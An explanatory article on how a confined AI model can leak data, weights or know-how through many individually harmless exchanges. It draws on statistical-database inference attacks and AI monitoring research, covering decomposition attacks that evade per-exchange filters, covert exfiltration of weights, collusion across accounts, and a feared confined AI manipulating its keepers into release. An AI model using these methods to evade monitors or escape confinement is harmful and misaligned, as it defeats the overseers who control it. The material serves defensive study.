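# Cumulative capability leakage from a confined AI through many individually harmless exchanges

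## What a confined model can give away, and what a filter sees

Cumulative capability leakage is the escape of data or knowledge from a restricted AI system through many individually harmless answers. Operators usually check answers one at a time, but a set of answers can reveal something that no single answer does. Keepers of statistical records knew this long before language models existed.

Suppose an office of twelve people keeps individual salaries secret but gives out the total pay of any group of five or more. Someone asks for the total for all twelve and gets £612,000, then asks for the total for the eleven who hold a driving licence and gets £558,000. Both requests obey the rule, but anyone who knows that the receptionist has no licence can subtract one total from the other to get the receptionist's salary, £54,000. Raising the minimum group size to ten would not block either request,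 and inspecting each total more carefully would not help, because each is harmless on its own.

In the AI version, a *confined model* takes the place of the salary file. It is an AI model that reaches the outside world only through a controlled channel, or that is not allowed to share certain knowledge. An *exchange* is one question to the model and its answer. A *per-exchange filter* allows or blocks each exchange without using earlier ones, while a *history-aware monitor* evaluates an exchange together with those before it. *Capability leakage* is what an outsider gains in knowledge or ability from the model's answers, beyond what the overseer meant to allow.

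### What a filter can test

Let an exchange be a pair (q, a) of a question and an answer. A per-exchange filter is a function f(q, a) that returns either allow or block. After k exchanges, an outsider has the set S = {(q₁, a₁), …, (qₖ, aₖ)}. Let H(S) be true when S is enough to reach some forbidden result. A filter that never makes a mistake guarantees that H is false for each pair in S taken alone, but it doesn't guarantee that H(S) is false, because the pairs together may be enough to reach the result even if no single pair is.

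*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) states the same condition for a list of requests, which together accomplish a harmful intent although none does so individually. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that ordinary users send the same requests for ordinary reasons. A better classifier of the current request therefore cannot solve the problem, because blocking the request may fail an honest user and allowing it may supply a missing piece of the harmful task. According to Sun and colleagues, most language-model services still judge only the current request.

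A history-aware monitor at least examines answers together, as it should. An outsider can ignore any answer, so extra answers never reduce what S yields, and a monitor with access to all of S can judge that one set instead of every possible combination. In practice, the gain looks real but moderate. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compared such a monitor with a standard one on cyber misuse campaigns spread over many conversations, mixed with ten times as many benign conversations. The history-aware monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of the campaigns and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of benign conversations. The standard monitor caught 75 per cent and refused something in 2.7 per cent. A monitor that misses more than one campaign in ten reduces the total leakage but does not cap it.

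A monitor also has to raise its flag at the right time. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor set-ups over transcripts of AI agents at work. When the harm came in pieces, the set-ups that judged the agent's actions scored a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen benign one about 95 per cent of the time. Yet on those same cases, every set-up was poor at raising its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. A flag raised after the last piece has gone out is too late to limit the leak, and one raised too early interrupts work that is still innocent.

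It can also be unclear which exchanges belong in S, because H concerns what one party holds, while the service's logs show accounts. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link to one user from the requests whose answers end up with one party. These two groups need not match. Several users may pool their answers, or one user may act through several accounts (either is *collusion*), and a single account may serve people who never share their answers with each other.

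### Confinement, from Lampson to the oracle

The term "confinement" comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a paper about shared computers. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the ways it might do so into three categories. Storage channels are places such as files, which the program writes and the owner later reads. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to get, especially the bill, since the program could encode data in the amount it charges. Covert channels are things nobody designed to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine, which another program can observe by timing its own work.

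Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would cut its capacity to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more. He described the machine-load channel as noisy, but said that suitable coding would get data through reliably however small the effect, provided it was not zero. The rate may be very low, but over enough time it still adds up to a large total, which a check on any one moment will not reveal.

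Lampson preferred masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into a channel. This is workable for the bill, since in industrial purchasing the buyer often works out the price from published terms and the seller accepts or refuses. Masking fails for a model that answers questions, because the answer is the legitimate channel and a caller who could determine it in advance would have no reason to ask. The remaining option, which Lampson offered as less demanding, is to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity.

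Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it could not save data from one call to the next. AI services often meet this requirement between conversations, but it does little to prevent cumulative leakage. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that the person using the agent remembers earlier conversations, even though the agent starts afresh each time.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to advanced AI, calling it the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined *oracles*, confined systems that act in the world only by answering questions, and found that even these were hard to control. The main fear in this literature was that a very capable system would use its answers to manipulate its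 keepers into releasing it. The possibility that strangers would extract its knowledge a little at a time was a lesser concern.

The cumulative problem arises even when an AI can send only approved messages. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle that must choose its answer from a list L of messages its keepers believe to be safe. Suppose the keepers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but they have vetted only the 32 individual messages, not the 1,024 possible pairs. Some pairs may be unsafe even if every message in L is safe, because two oracles might each give a harmless half of a dangerous whole.

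Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to settle each oracle's reward completely before asking the next question, so that no oracle gains by planning across several answers. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, which removes its motive to manipulate readers. They set no limit on how much it may say. Both designs address only the system's motives, so neither stops an outsider from asking honest questions and combining the honest answers on their own.

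### Three things that can leak, and how to count them

*Stored data* means records and private documents that the model can access. The natural measure of total leakage is the number of bits by which the answers have reduced an outsider's uncertainty. A four-digit number has 10,000 possible values, so an outsider who knows nothing about it starts with log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of uncertainty. Leakage is complete when none remains. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage this way for secret numbers placed in a model's context, the text it works from while answering.

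Measuring leakage in bits gives a simple upper bound, which is the channel's capacity per message times the number of messages. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) accepts this bound but objects to what people infer from it about harm. Whether someone has a certain diagnosis is one bit. If the sender can pick the most damaging fact and the receiver will understand which fact is meant, a channel with almost no capacity can do most of the harm. On this argument, a bound in bits supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender has no strategy, the sender and receiver lack the common ground to settle on a fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the most harmful fact requires. The objection seems right for medical files but much weaker for material whose value depends on its volume.

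A model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, are bulk material of this kind. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without a filter. Total leakage is a volume of data, best given as a share of the model's size. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in about a day. Their defence re-runs the model and compares its output with what the server sent. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of traffic the attacker could use to under 0.5 per cent. At that rate, stealing the one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days.

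The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for small secrets. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), a related test failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when they sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a token is a word or part of one). At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte takes roughly 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit cryptographic key takes about 4,300, the length of a long article.

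*Know-how* is what an outsider can do after the exchanges but could not do before, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a change in the outsider's belief. If p₀ is the probability the outsider gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before any exchange, and p₁ is the probability after all of them, the leakage is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). For a question with four options, a rise from 0.25 to 0.9 is a leakage of 1.66 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The logarithm is multiplied by p₁ because on its own it would give a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same score as one from 0.1 to 0.9, though in the first case the outsider still has almost no idea of the answer. Since p₁ depends on the whole set of answers, the formula gives the total leakage directly.

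Isak and Dressman count components instead. They define a capability as something an interaction has produced, such as code or a document, that a person could combine with products of other sessions. Experts list the n components of a harmful objective, and the monitor records which of them a given user has obtained and reports the result as "k of n". Repeats and irrelevant sessions don't raise the count, and it never goes down.

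Each unit requires someone to have written down the forbidden thing beforehand, as an answer or a list of parts, so a route to the same end that the experts did not foresee scores zero. Isak and Dressman also give every component equal weight when they score how far an attempt got, which can hardly be accurate when one part is a web form and another takes real expertise. Neither unit fits *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because the know-how transferred is broad and nobody has itemised it.

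### Two sources of leakage

In the office example, the totals were accurate and meant what they appeared to mean, and the enquirer did all the work of extraction. Much leakage from AI models happens the same way. An outsider combines answers that have no hidden content, and a reader with all the answers and enough expertise could in principle notice what they were leading to.

A model can also leak information it was told to withhold through traces in its ordinary answers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but it influenced the setting and imagery. A second model, shown two stories and asked which went with a given word, chose correctly up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fairoze and colleagues found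 traces of secret numbers in answers to unrelated, harmless requests. Their best decoder for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the uncertainty about a two-digit secret from 6.64 bits to 0.54, although all eight models in the study had refused every direct request for the number.

Such traces may be too faint to matter in one answer, but they accumulate by multiplication. The ideal reader in Fairoze and colleagues' analysis takes each candidate secret, calculates how probable each answer would be if that candidate were true, and multiplies the results. If each of fifty independent answers is only 1.1 times as probable under the true value as under a rival, all fifty together are about 117 times as probable. A monitor that reads for meaning could read all fifty and find nothing, so giving it a longer history is not enough to catch this kind of leak. Someone has to test the answers statistically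 against the secret.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs are the only evidence that covers outsiders nobody has thought of yet. The oldest proofs are about *query auditing*, which means deciding from the record of past queries whether a database can safely answer the next one. Later proofs are about *differential privacy*, a guarantee that one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor. The proofs hold exactly for systems that satisfy their assumptions, but a language model answering in free text satisfies few of those assumptions.

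Experiments show what a particular method recovered from particular material, whether census tables or a model's stories. A success proves that a leak exists and sets a lower limit on its size, but a failure is much weaker evidence that nothing leaks, since a better decoder may succeed.

Statistical agencies show what happens when an institution must limit its total disclosure and answer to people who want more detail. Records from deployed AI services come closest to the case of interest because they involve real outsiders questioning models at scale, but they contain only what the operators noticed and chose to publish.

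## Proofs about exact answers: when permitted queries fix a secret

The office in the salary example set a minimum group size but no maximum, so the enquirer could compare all twelve people with eleven of them. Database designers in the 1970s knew that trick and blocked it by setting both limits. In a file of n records, the system answered a query only if the group it described held at least k records and at most n − k. This did not keep individual records confidential, though many designers and users believed it did. The researchers who showed why went on to ask how much better a keeper could do by remembering earlier queries.

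### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), tested the rule on an invented college file of twelve employees. They set k at 2, so the system answered queries about groups of 2 to 10. Someone wants to know what Dodd earns and knows that she is the only female computer science professor. The system refuses a query about that group of one. But it gives the total pay of all five women, $90,000, and of the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The system also gives the two head counts, 5 and 4, so the enquirer can check beforehand that the description fits only one person.

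The group of four women is a *tracker*, a permitted group that helps someone work out the answer to a forbidden query. Jan Schlorer, who devised this kind, built each tracker from facts already known about the target, so every new target needed a new one. Denning and colleagues removed that requirement. Their *general tracker* is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k records. In the college file that means 4 to 8 people, and the seven men will do. Write q(G) for the total over a group G, and "not-T" for everyone outside T. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

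q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not-T) − [q(T) + q(not-T)].

The part in square brackets is the total for the whole file, which the rule forbids anyone to request directly. The two groups before it count everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the total leaves only C. In Dodd's case, the men plus Dodd earn $119,000, the women (including her) earn $90,000 and everyone in the file earns $194,000, which gives $15,000 again. The size condition on T ensures that the system will answer every query in the formula. T and not-T each have between 2k and n − 2k records, so adding fewer than k more keeps each group below n − k. A similar formula handles groups that are too large to ask about. One tracker therefore lets someone who knows nothing about the people in the file work out the answer to any query about them.

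Raising k gives less protection than one would expect. No general tracker can exist once k exceeds n/4, but Denning and colleagues found a method that uses a pair of groups and works for k up to n/3. With k = 4, the college system answers only queries about groups of 4 to 8 people, but two such queries still reveal Dodd's political contributions. The four mathematicians gave $900 in total, and the mathematicians and Dodd gave $950, so Dodd gave $50.

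Suitable groups are not rare. A file has a general tracker whenever n is at least 4k and its records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that a query can tell apart. Schlorer had found that ten characteristics were enough to distinguish 98 per cent of the records in a medical database. He also calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups are trackers, so an enquirer could find one by guessing. The same variety among records that makes a file worth studying also supplies the trackers. Denning and colleagues concluded that a keeper cannot both promise complete secrecy and give exact statistics for any group a user defines.

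Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), classify the size rule as a "memoryless" control, or a per-exchange filter in the terms used here. They also describe a stricter memoryless control. Without recording what a user has asked, the system works out which other groups someone could calculate from this answer together with others that it might permit, and checks the sizes of those groups too. This can make the filter much safer, but it requires treating every user as though they had already asked everything else. If users may define groups with any combination of "and", "or" and "not", the system has to check every cell of the table formed by the characteristics in the query, and refuse the entire table if a single cell is sensitive.

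### Nine donors and twelve totals

A tracker is one method of extracting a value, but to prove that a set of answers is safe, a keeper needs a definition of compromise that covers every method. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) defines compromise using two sets. UNKNOWN contains the values a user may not learn. KNOWN contains the values the user has, whether from earlier answers or from outside, and grows with each query. Compromise occurs when the sets first share a value. More exactly, a series of answers compromises the file if some protected value is the same in every possible file that would have given those answers.

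Their example concerns nine political donors.

| Donor | Industry | Party | Favour shown by the administration | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Steel | Democrat | High | Northeast |
| C2 | Steel | Republican | Medium | West |
| C3 | Steel | Independent | Low | South |
| C4 | Sugar | Democrat | Medium | Northeast |
| C5 | Sugar | Republican | Low | Northeast |
| C6 | Sugar | Independent | High | West |
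| C7 | Oil | Democrat | Low | South |
| C8 | Oil | Republican | High | South |
| C9 | Oil | Independent | Medium | West |

A user may ask only for the total given by everyone who shares one attribute. That allows twelve queries, each covering three donors. In thousands of dollars, the answers are: steel 270, sugar 120, oil 540; Democrats 186, Republicans 564, independents 180; high favour 510, medium 246, low 174; Northeast 90, West 330, South 510. No two of these totals isolate anyone, since two different groups of three can never differ by a single person. Yet together they fix every gift, as elimination shows:

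1. Sugar and the Northeast share C4 and C5. Subtracting one total from the other leaves C6 − C1 = 30, so C6 = C1 + 30.
2. Oil and the South share C7 and C8, so in the same way C9 = C3 + 30.
3. The independents are C3, C6 and C9. Substituting gives C1 + 2·C3 + 60 = 180, so C3 = 60 − C1/2.
4. The Democrats and the Northeast share C1 and C4, so C7 = C5 + 96.
5. The low-favour donors are C3, C5 and C7, so C3 + 2·C5 + 96 = 174. This gives C5 = 9 + C1/4 and C7 = 105 + C1/4.
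6. The high-favour donors are C1, C6 and C8, so C8 = 480 − 2·C1.
7. The southern donors are C3, C7 and C8. Adding the three expressions gives 645 − 2.25·C1 = 510, so C1 = 60.

C1 gave $60,000, and the other eight amounts follow by substitution. Outside knowledge makes this much easier. A user who already knew C1's gift would need only the sugar and Northeast totals to learn that C6 gave $90,000.

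Dobkin and colleagues then proved that a keeper can force the enquirer to ask a minimum number of questions. Suppose every query is a sum over exactly k records, no two queries have more than r records in common, and the enquirer already knows l of the values. The number of queries needed to learn a new value is then at least

1 + (k − (l + 1))/r.

The proof is a counting argument. To isolate one value, the enquirer adds and subtracts totals until all the other unknown values cancel out. An unknown value that appears in only one total cannot cancel. The first query covers k records. The target and the l values the enquirer already knows need not cancel, but each of the other k − (l + 1) records must appear again in a later query. Each later query can repeat at most r of them, so the enquirer needs at least (k − (l + 1))/r more queries.

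With k = 100, r = 5 and no outside knowledge, the formula gives 20.8, so the enquirer needs at least 21 queries. If the enquirer already knows 49 of the values, the minimum is 11. A keeper who enforces the overlap limit and stops after 20 queries therefore has a proof that an enquirer with no outside knowledge cannot determine any value by any method. This is an early example of a budget. The guarantee depends on both limits. Without the overlap limit, an enquirer who knows one colleague's salary can work out the target's with two queries, one for the total of that colleague and some others, and one for the total of the target and the same others.

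The bound is also fairly tight. When r = 1 and the enquirer knows nothing in advance, the bound is k queries, and Dobkin and colleagues constructed a series of 2k − 1 that succeeds in any file of at least k² − k + 1 records. For groups of 100, the minimum in such a file is therefore between 100 and 199 queries. With groups of the same size, no series works in a file of fewer than 5,050 records, because the enquirer runs out of new records before completing the queries needed for the cancellation.

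An overlap limit can protect the nine donors' gifts. Suppose r = 1 and someone asks for the regional totals last. The system would refuse all three, since each region shares two donors with some industry or party. The nine remaining totals don't fix any donor's gift. For example, adding $1,000 to each of C1, C5 and C9 and subtracting $1,000 from each of C2, C6 and C7 leaves all nine totals unchanged.

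Later surveys criticised the method as a practical defence. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), observed that for typical values of k and r the required number of queries is too small to hinder anyone. The overlap limit also prevents the system from releasing figures for both a group and a part of it, such as all patients and the patients on a given treatment. Denning and Schlorer dismissed overlap control because most statistical studies need such pairs. The guarantee also covers only exact values, so it might still hold after 20 queries even if the enquirer knew someone's salary to within a few dollars.

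Statistics other than sums can also reveal individual values. For medians of k distinct values, with k odd, Dobkin and colleagues showed that at most 3(k + 1)/2 + 2 queries are needed to determine somebody's value exactly. For medians of nine values, that is 17 queries.

### Auditing the whole record

An overlap limit refuses many harmless queries because it is based only on how much two groups share. Query auditing instead checks what the answers imply together. For sums, this check is ordinary linear algebra, and *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) turned it into a working procedure called Audit Expert.

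Each answered total is an equation whose unknowns are the confidential values. The auditor stores it as a row of a matrix with one column per person, entering 1 if the query included that person and 0 otherwise. When a new query arrives, the auditor appends its row and simplifies the matrix by adding and subtracting multiples of rows, as in solving simultaneous equations. If this produces a row with a single non-zero entry, the answers would fix that person's value, so the auditor refuses the query.

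If the five women in the college file are listed in the order Cook, Dodd, Flynn, Irons, Knapp, the query for their total salary is the row (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The query for the total of the four who are not computer science professors is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second row from the first leaves (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which is Dodd's salary, so the auditor refuses whichever of the two queries comes second. For sums of numbers that could take any value, the auditor refuses every query whose answer would fix somebody's value and answers all others exactly. The time needed for each query grows with the square of the number of records, which was practical for small databases in 1982.

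Audit Expert counts a secret as compromised only when the answers determine it exactly, and this definition causes more trouble than the arithmetic. The system would give the total pay of the two women in computer science, $18,000, because the total doesn't determine either salary. But one of the women, Irons, knows that she earns $3,000 and can work out what the other, Dodd, earns. An administrator can enter such outside knowledge into the matrix, but only if somebody has thought of it. The system also fails to detect answers that reveal a salary approximately. Because each answer restricts later ones, the order of the queries affects how much useful information the system can release. Choosing the largest safe set of statistics is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that always solves such problems quickly. A file that changes needs further precautions, since comparing the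 same total before and after someone joins the payroll reveals the newcomer's salary.

Linear algebra is no longer enough when the secret is a yes or a no. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives a small example, recast here with four patients, W, X, Y and Z, who may or may not have a certain diagnosis. The system reveals that exactly one of W, X and Y has it, exactly one of Y and Z, and exactly one of X and Z. Together, these counts reveal whether each patient has the diagnosis. The last two counts mean that X and Y are alike. They cannot both have it, because the first count would then be at least two, so neither does, and W and Z do. An auditor that treated the unknowns as ordinary numbers would have approved all three counts, because the equations also have infinitely many fractional solutions, such as a quarter each for X and Y, a half for W and three-quarters for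 Z.

An auditor for yes/no data therefore has to reason about combinations. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2000 that deciding whether the answers fix a patient's diagnosis is coNP-complete. Two sets of diagnoses that fit all the answers but differ on that patient are enough to show that the diagnosis is still open. Showing that it is fixed requires ruling out every combination in which it is different, and forty patients have about a trillion possible combinations. A method that was fast in every case would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Many real files may be easy to check, but an auditor cannot count on getting one.

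The result also applies to monitors that read free text. A model can state the same counts in sentences, so deciding whether text answers imply a forbidden conclusion is in general at least as hard as deciding it for counts.

Kleinberg and colleagues also offered a quicker test, but an auditor using it will refuse some harmless queries. A patient is safe if some other patient has the opposite diagnosis and has appeared in exactly the same queries, because swapping the two would leave every answer unchanged. If every patient has such a partner, the answers reveal nobody's diagnosis. To apply the test, the auditor has to look up the true diagnoses before deciding whether to answer, which creates another leak.

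### When a refusal is an answer

Suppose a system has revealed that three people's scores add up to 15, and someone then asks for the highest score. If it is 7, the system can safely answer, because the scores could be 7, 7 and 1 or 7, 4 and 4, and any of the three people could have the 7. The same is true of any other maximum above 5. The maximum cannot be below 5, and it is exactly 5 only if all three people scored 5. An auditor that checks the true maximum and refuses only when the answer would determine anyone's score will therefore refuse only in that case. Anyone who knows how the auditor works can then infer all three scores from the refusal.

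Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim identified this as a general fault in *Denials leak information* (2013), which began as a 2005 conference paper. Earlier work had mostly considered *offline* auditing, which checks a finished list of queries and true answers for a breach. An *online* auditor has to decide whether to answer each query as it arrives. The natural design was to add the new answer to the record, run the offline test, and refuse the query if the test failed. But the decision then depends on an answer the user has not seen, so the user can learn something about that answer from the decision.

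Kenthapadi's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in a file. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, have different salaries. The attacker learns the highest of the four, then asks for the highest among A, B and C. If D earns the most, a true answer would be lower than the first and reveal D's salary, so the auditor refuses, but the refusal reveals it too. If the auditor answers, the attacker asks for the higher of A and B, and a refusal reveals C's salary if C earns the most. In a file divided randomly into groups of four, refusals reveal one salary in half the groups, or one person in eight.

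A refusal can also reveal a secret when combined with later answers. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from learning a value to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first and second values, so both must be very near 0 or both very near 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second value therefore cannot be near 100, so the first two are near 0 and the third is near 50. An auditor that records only its answers misses the information its refusals reveal.

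Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is *simulatable auditing*, in which the auditor decides whether to answer using only the past queries, their answers and the new query, never the true answer to the new query. The user has the same information and could in principle simulate the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data. The auditor refuses if a true reply would compromise any file consistent with the answers so far, even when the actual file would have been safe.

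The auditor for sums described above already meets the definition, because its decisions depend on who is in each group and not on what they earn. For the three scores, a simulatable auditor would refuse to give the maximum whatever the scores were, since 5, 5 and 5 is always possible. The drawback is that a user whose file held 10, 4 and 1 would be denied a harmless answer.

How many queries an auditor must refuse depends on the data. If the values are yes/no and secrecy must be exact, an auditor that refuses whenever some possible file would be compromised has to refuse the first query, whatever it is, because any count might equal zero or the size of the group, and either would reveal the value of everyone in it. Sums allow far more answers. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor of sums on a large database can answer most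 queries. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed how to audit maxima in a simulatable way. They also replaced the all-or-nothing definition of compromise with a stricter, probabilistic one, under which the answers must not greatly change the probability that a value lies in any small interval, and gave a simulatable auditor for sums that meets it.

Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, instead allow refusals to leak some information. Their auditor calculates everything each refusal reveals and takes it into account, along with the answers, in every later decision. Researchers working on security policies for programs arrived at much the same safeguard as Kenthapadi and colleagues. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a system that estimates an attacker's belief about a secret, such as someone's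 age, and rejects a query if the answer would make the attacker too confident of the true value. Because a rejection could itself reveal information, the system runs this check for every possible secret, not only the real one.

A confined model's refusals can also reveal secrets. A per-exchange filter f(q, a) takes the draft answer as an input, so its decision can depend on a secret in the draft. Suppose a model has access to a company's list of planned site closures, and the filter blocks any draft that identifies a site on the list. Someone who asks whether a site will close gets a "no" if it is staying open and a refusal if it is due to close, so they can infer the closure from the refusal. Refusing every question about closures would prevent this, but it would also withhold many harmless answers. Similarly, if a filter blocked correct steps of a dangerous procedure but let mistaken ones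 through, each refusal would confirm that a step was correct.

An operator can meet the definition with a separate filter that has no access to the secret and sees only the questions and the answers already released. This filter cannot detect a secret that appears in the answer to an unrelated question, so the operator still needs to check outputs, and refusals from that check may leak information. It is harder to show that a model's own refusals meet the definition, because the model has the secret in its context or weights, and an outsider without the secret has no obvious way to reproduce its decisions.

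### Users who pool their answers

All of these guarantees concern a single record of queries and answers, and users who collude may hold answers from several.

Suppose one user asks for the total pay of all five women in the college file and another asks for the total pay of the four who are not computer science professors. If the auditor keeps a separate log for each user, each log contains one harmless row and both queries pass. The two users can then subtract one total from the other to get Dodd's salary. The auditor has proved only that no user's own answers fix a value, not that two users' combined answers don't. Dobkin and colleagues' bound fails in the same way. It assumes that no two queries overlap in more than r records, but a limit applied to each user separately doesn't restrict the overlap between users, so two people with one query each can learn what should take 21 queries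 under the formula. Adam and Wortmann listed this among the main weaknesses of overlap control.

With exact answers, one extra account can turn no disclosure into complete disclosure, whereas noise makes the loss more gradual. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) studies services in which a language model looks up documents from a shared index. It finds that, under one common way of adding noise, the joint leakage to colluding accounts grows as the square root of their number. For a hundred accounts, that is on the order of ten times the amount stated in each account's guarantee.

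A keeper could audit coalitions up to some size. To cover every pair among 1,000 users, the auditor would have to combine the asker's log with each of the other 999 users' logs in turn and check each new query against every combination. For groups of three, each query would require nearly half a million such checks. This is feasible for simple sums, but the proof holds only if no coalition is larger than the keeper assumed. One person with several accounts counts as several users, and services do find single operators behind many accounts, so without reliable identity checks the keeper has little basis for that assumption.

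If the auditor keeps a single log for all users and the whole record fixes no value, no coalition can find one by pooling its answers, because those answers are all part of that record. Users then have to share a limited supply of answers. In a file of N people, a safe record of sums contains at most N − 1 independent rows, because N of them would determine every value. Once the supply runs out, the auditor can answer only queries whose results already follow from earlier answers. A shared auditor for the college file could therefore give out at most eleven independent salary totals to all its users combined.

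Answering one user's query can make it impossible to answer a later user's. If somebody begins by asking for the total pay of the women who are not computer science professors, nobody can afterwards have the total for all women, a far more common request. A few unusual queries, innocent or malicious, can permanently block standard statistics. The database's keeper may answer the most useful queries first and leave the remainder to users, or reserve a share for each user, but neither arrangement allows more answers in total. The problem would be much worse for a public AI service. If the operator assumed that one reader knew everything the model had told all its customers, the combined answers might be enough for a forbidden result very early on, even if no actual person had more than a handful of them.

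A shared log also weakens the guarantee about refusals. Simulatable auditing assumes that the user knows the whole history on which the auditor bases its decision, but with a shared log each user sees only their own part. Someone who gets an unexpected refusal for a sum can infer that another person has asked about an overlapping group, and perhaps which group. For maxima, the auditor's decision may also depend on the answers it gave other people, so a refusal can reveal something about the protected values themselves.

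## Proofs about noisy answers: how privacy losses add up

The auditors described so far either answered exactly or refused. A keeper can also use *noise infusion*, adding a random amount to each answer. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives the example of an employer who asks its health insurer how many employees have claimed for a certain condition. The count is 416 one day and 417 the next, and one person joined the company in between. If the insurer reported 420 and then 415, the employer would learn very little about the newcomer, and both figures would still be accurate enough for planning.

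Repeated questions weaken this protection. If the noise is typically about 5 and the insurer adds new noise to each reply, an employer who asks the same question a thousand times and averages the replies will be off by only about 0.16. The insurer can prevent this by storing its first reply and repeating it, but the employer can then ask a thousand different questions about overlapping groups. Someone who wants to limit the total leakage therefore needs to know how much the noise in each answer must grow as the number of answers increases.

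### When the noise is too small

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a file that holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of n people. Someone querying the file names a group and asks how many of its members have a 1. The file's keeper may change each answer by up to E.

Suppose first that the keeper answers for every possible group. The outsider looks for a candidate file whose counts are all within E of the answers. At least one exists, because the true file fits. Consider the group of people who have a 1 in the true file and a 0 in the candidate. Its true count is its full size, and its count in the candidate is zero. The keeper's answer is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people with a 0 in the true file and a 1 in the candidate, so any candidate that fits is wrong about at most 4E people.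 In a file of 10,000 people, the outsider could get at least 96 per cent of the bits right even if every answer were off by as much as 100.

Nobody could ask about every group, since 10,000 people form 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them. Dinur and Nissim's main result needs only about n log² n questions, provided the errors are well below √n:

1. The outsider asks about random groups, including each person on the toss of a coin.
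2. Take any candidate file that is wrong about a substantial share of the people. In a random group its mistakes partly cancel, but its count will typically still differ from the true count by something on the order of √n.
3. Because the keeper's errors are much smaller than that, each question has a fair chance of contradicting the candidate. The whole series almost certainly eliminates every candidate that is badly wrong.
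4. The outsider finds a surviving candidate by linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear constraints at once. It treats each bit as a number between 0 and 1, and the outsider rounds the results.

The share of people whose records the outsider gets wrong shrinks towards zero as the file grows. Recovering individual records from totals in this way is called *reconstruction*, and it does not depend on how the keeper chose the errors.

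If the n people are a random sample from a larger population, a count that covers about half of them has a sampling error of roughly √n/2, which is of the same order as the √n threshold. Statisticians would prefer to add noise much smaller than this error, but noise that small does not protect the respondents if the keeper answers enough questions.

Dwork and Yekhanin strengthened this result in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (2008). Their outsider asks exactly n questions, all fixed in advance, and needs about n log n steps to process the answers, where the earlier method could need more than n⁵. The answers yield a Fourier transform of the file, and inverting it spreads the keeper's errors thinly over all the records. Their proof implies that if each error is at most E, the outsider gets at most 36E² bits wrong. For a file of 1,048,576 people and errors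 of up to 10, that is at most 3,600 people, or about a third of one per cent. This limit doesn't depend on n, so with the same noise the outsider recovers a larger share of a larger file.

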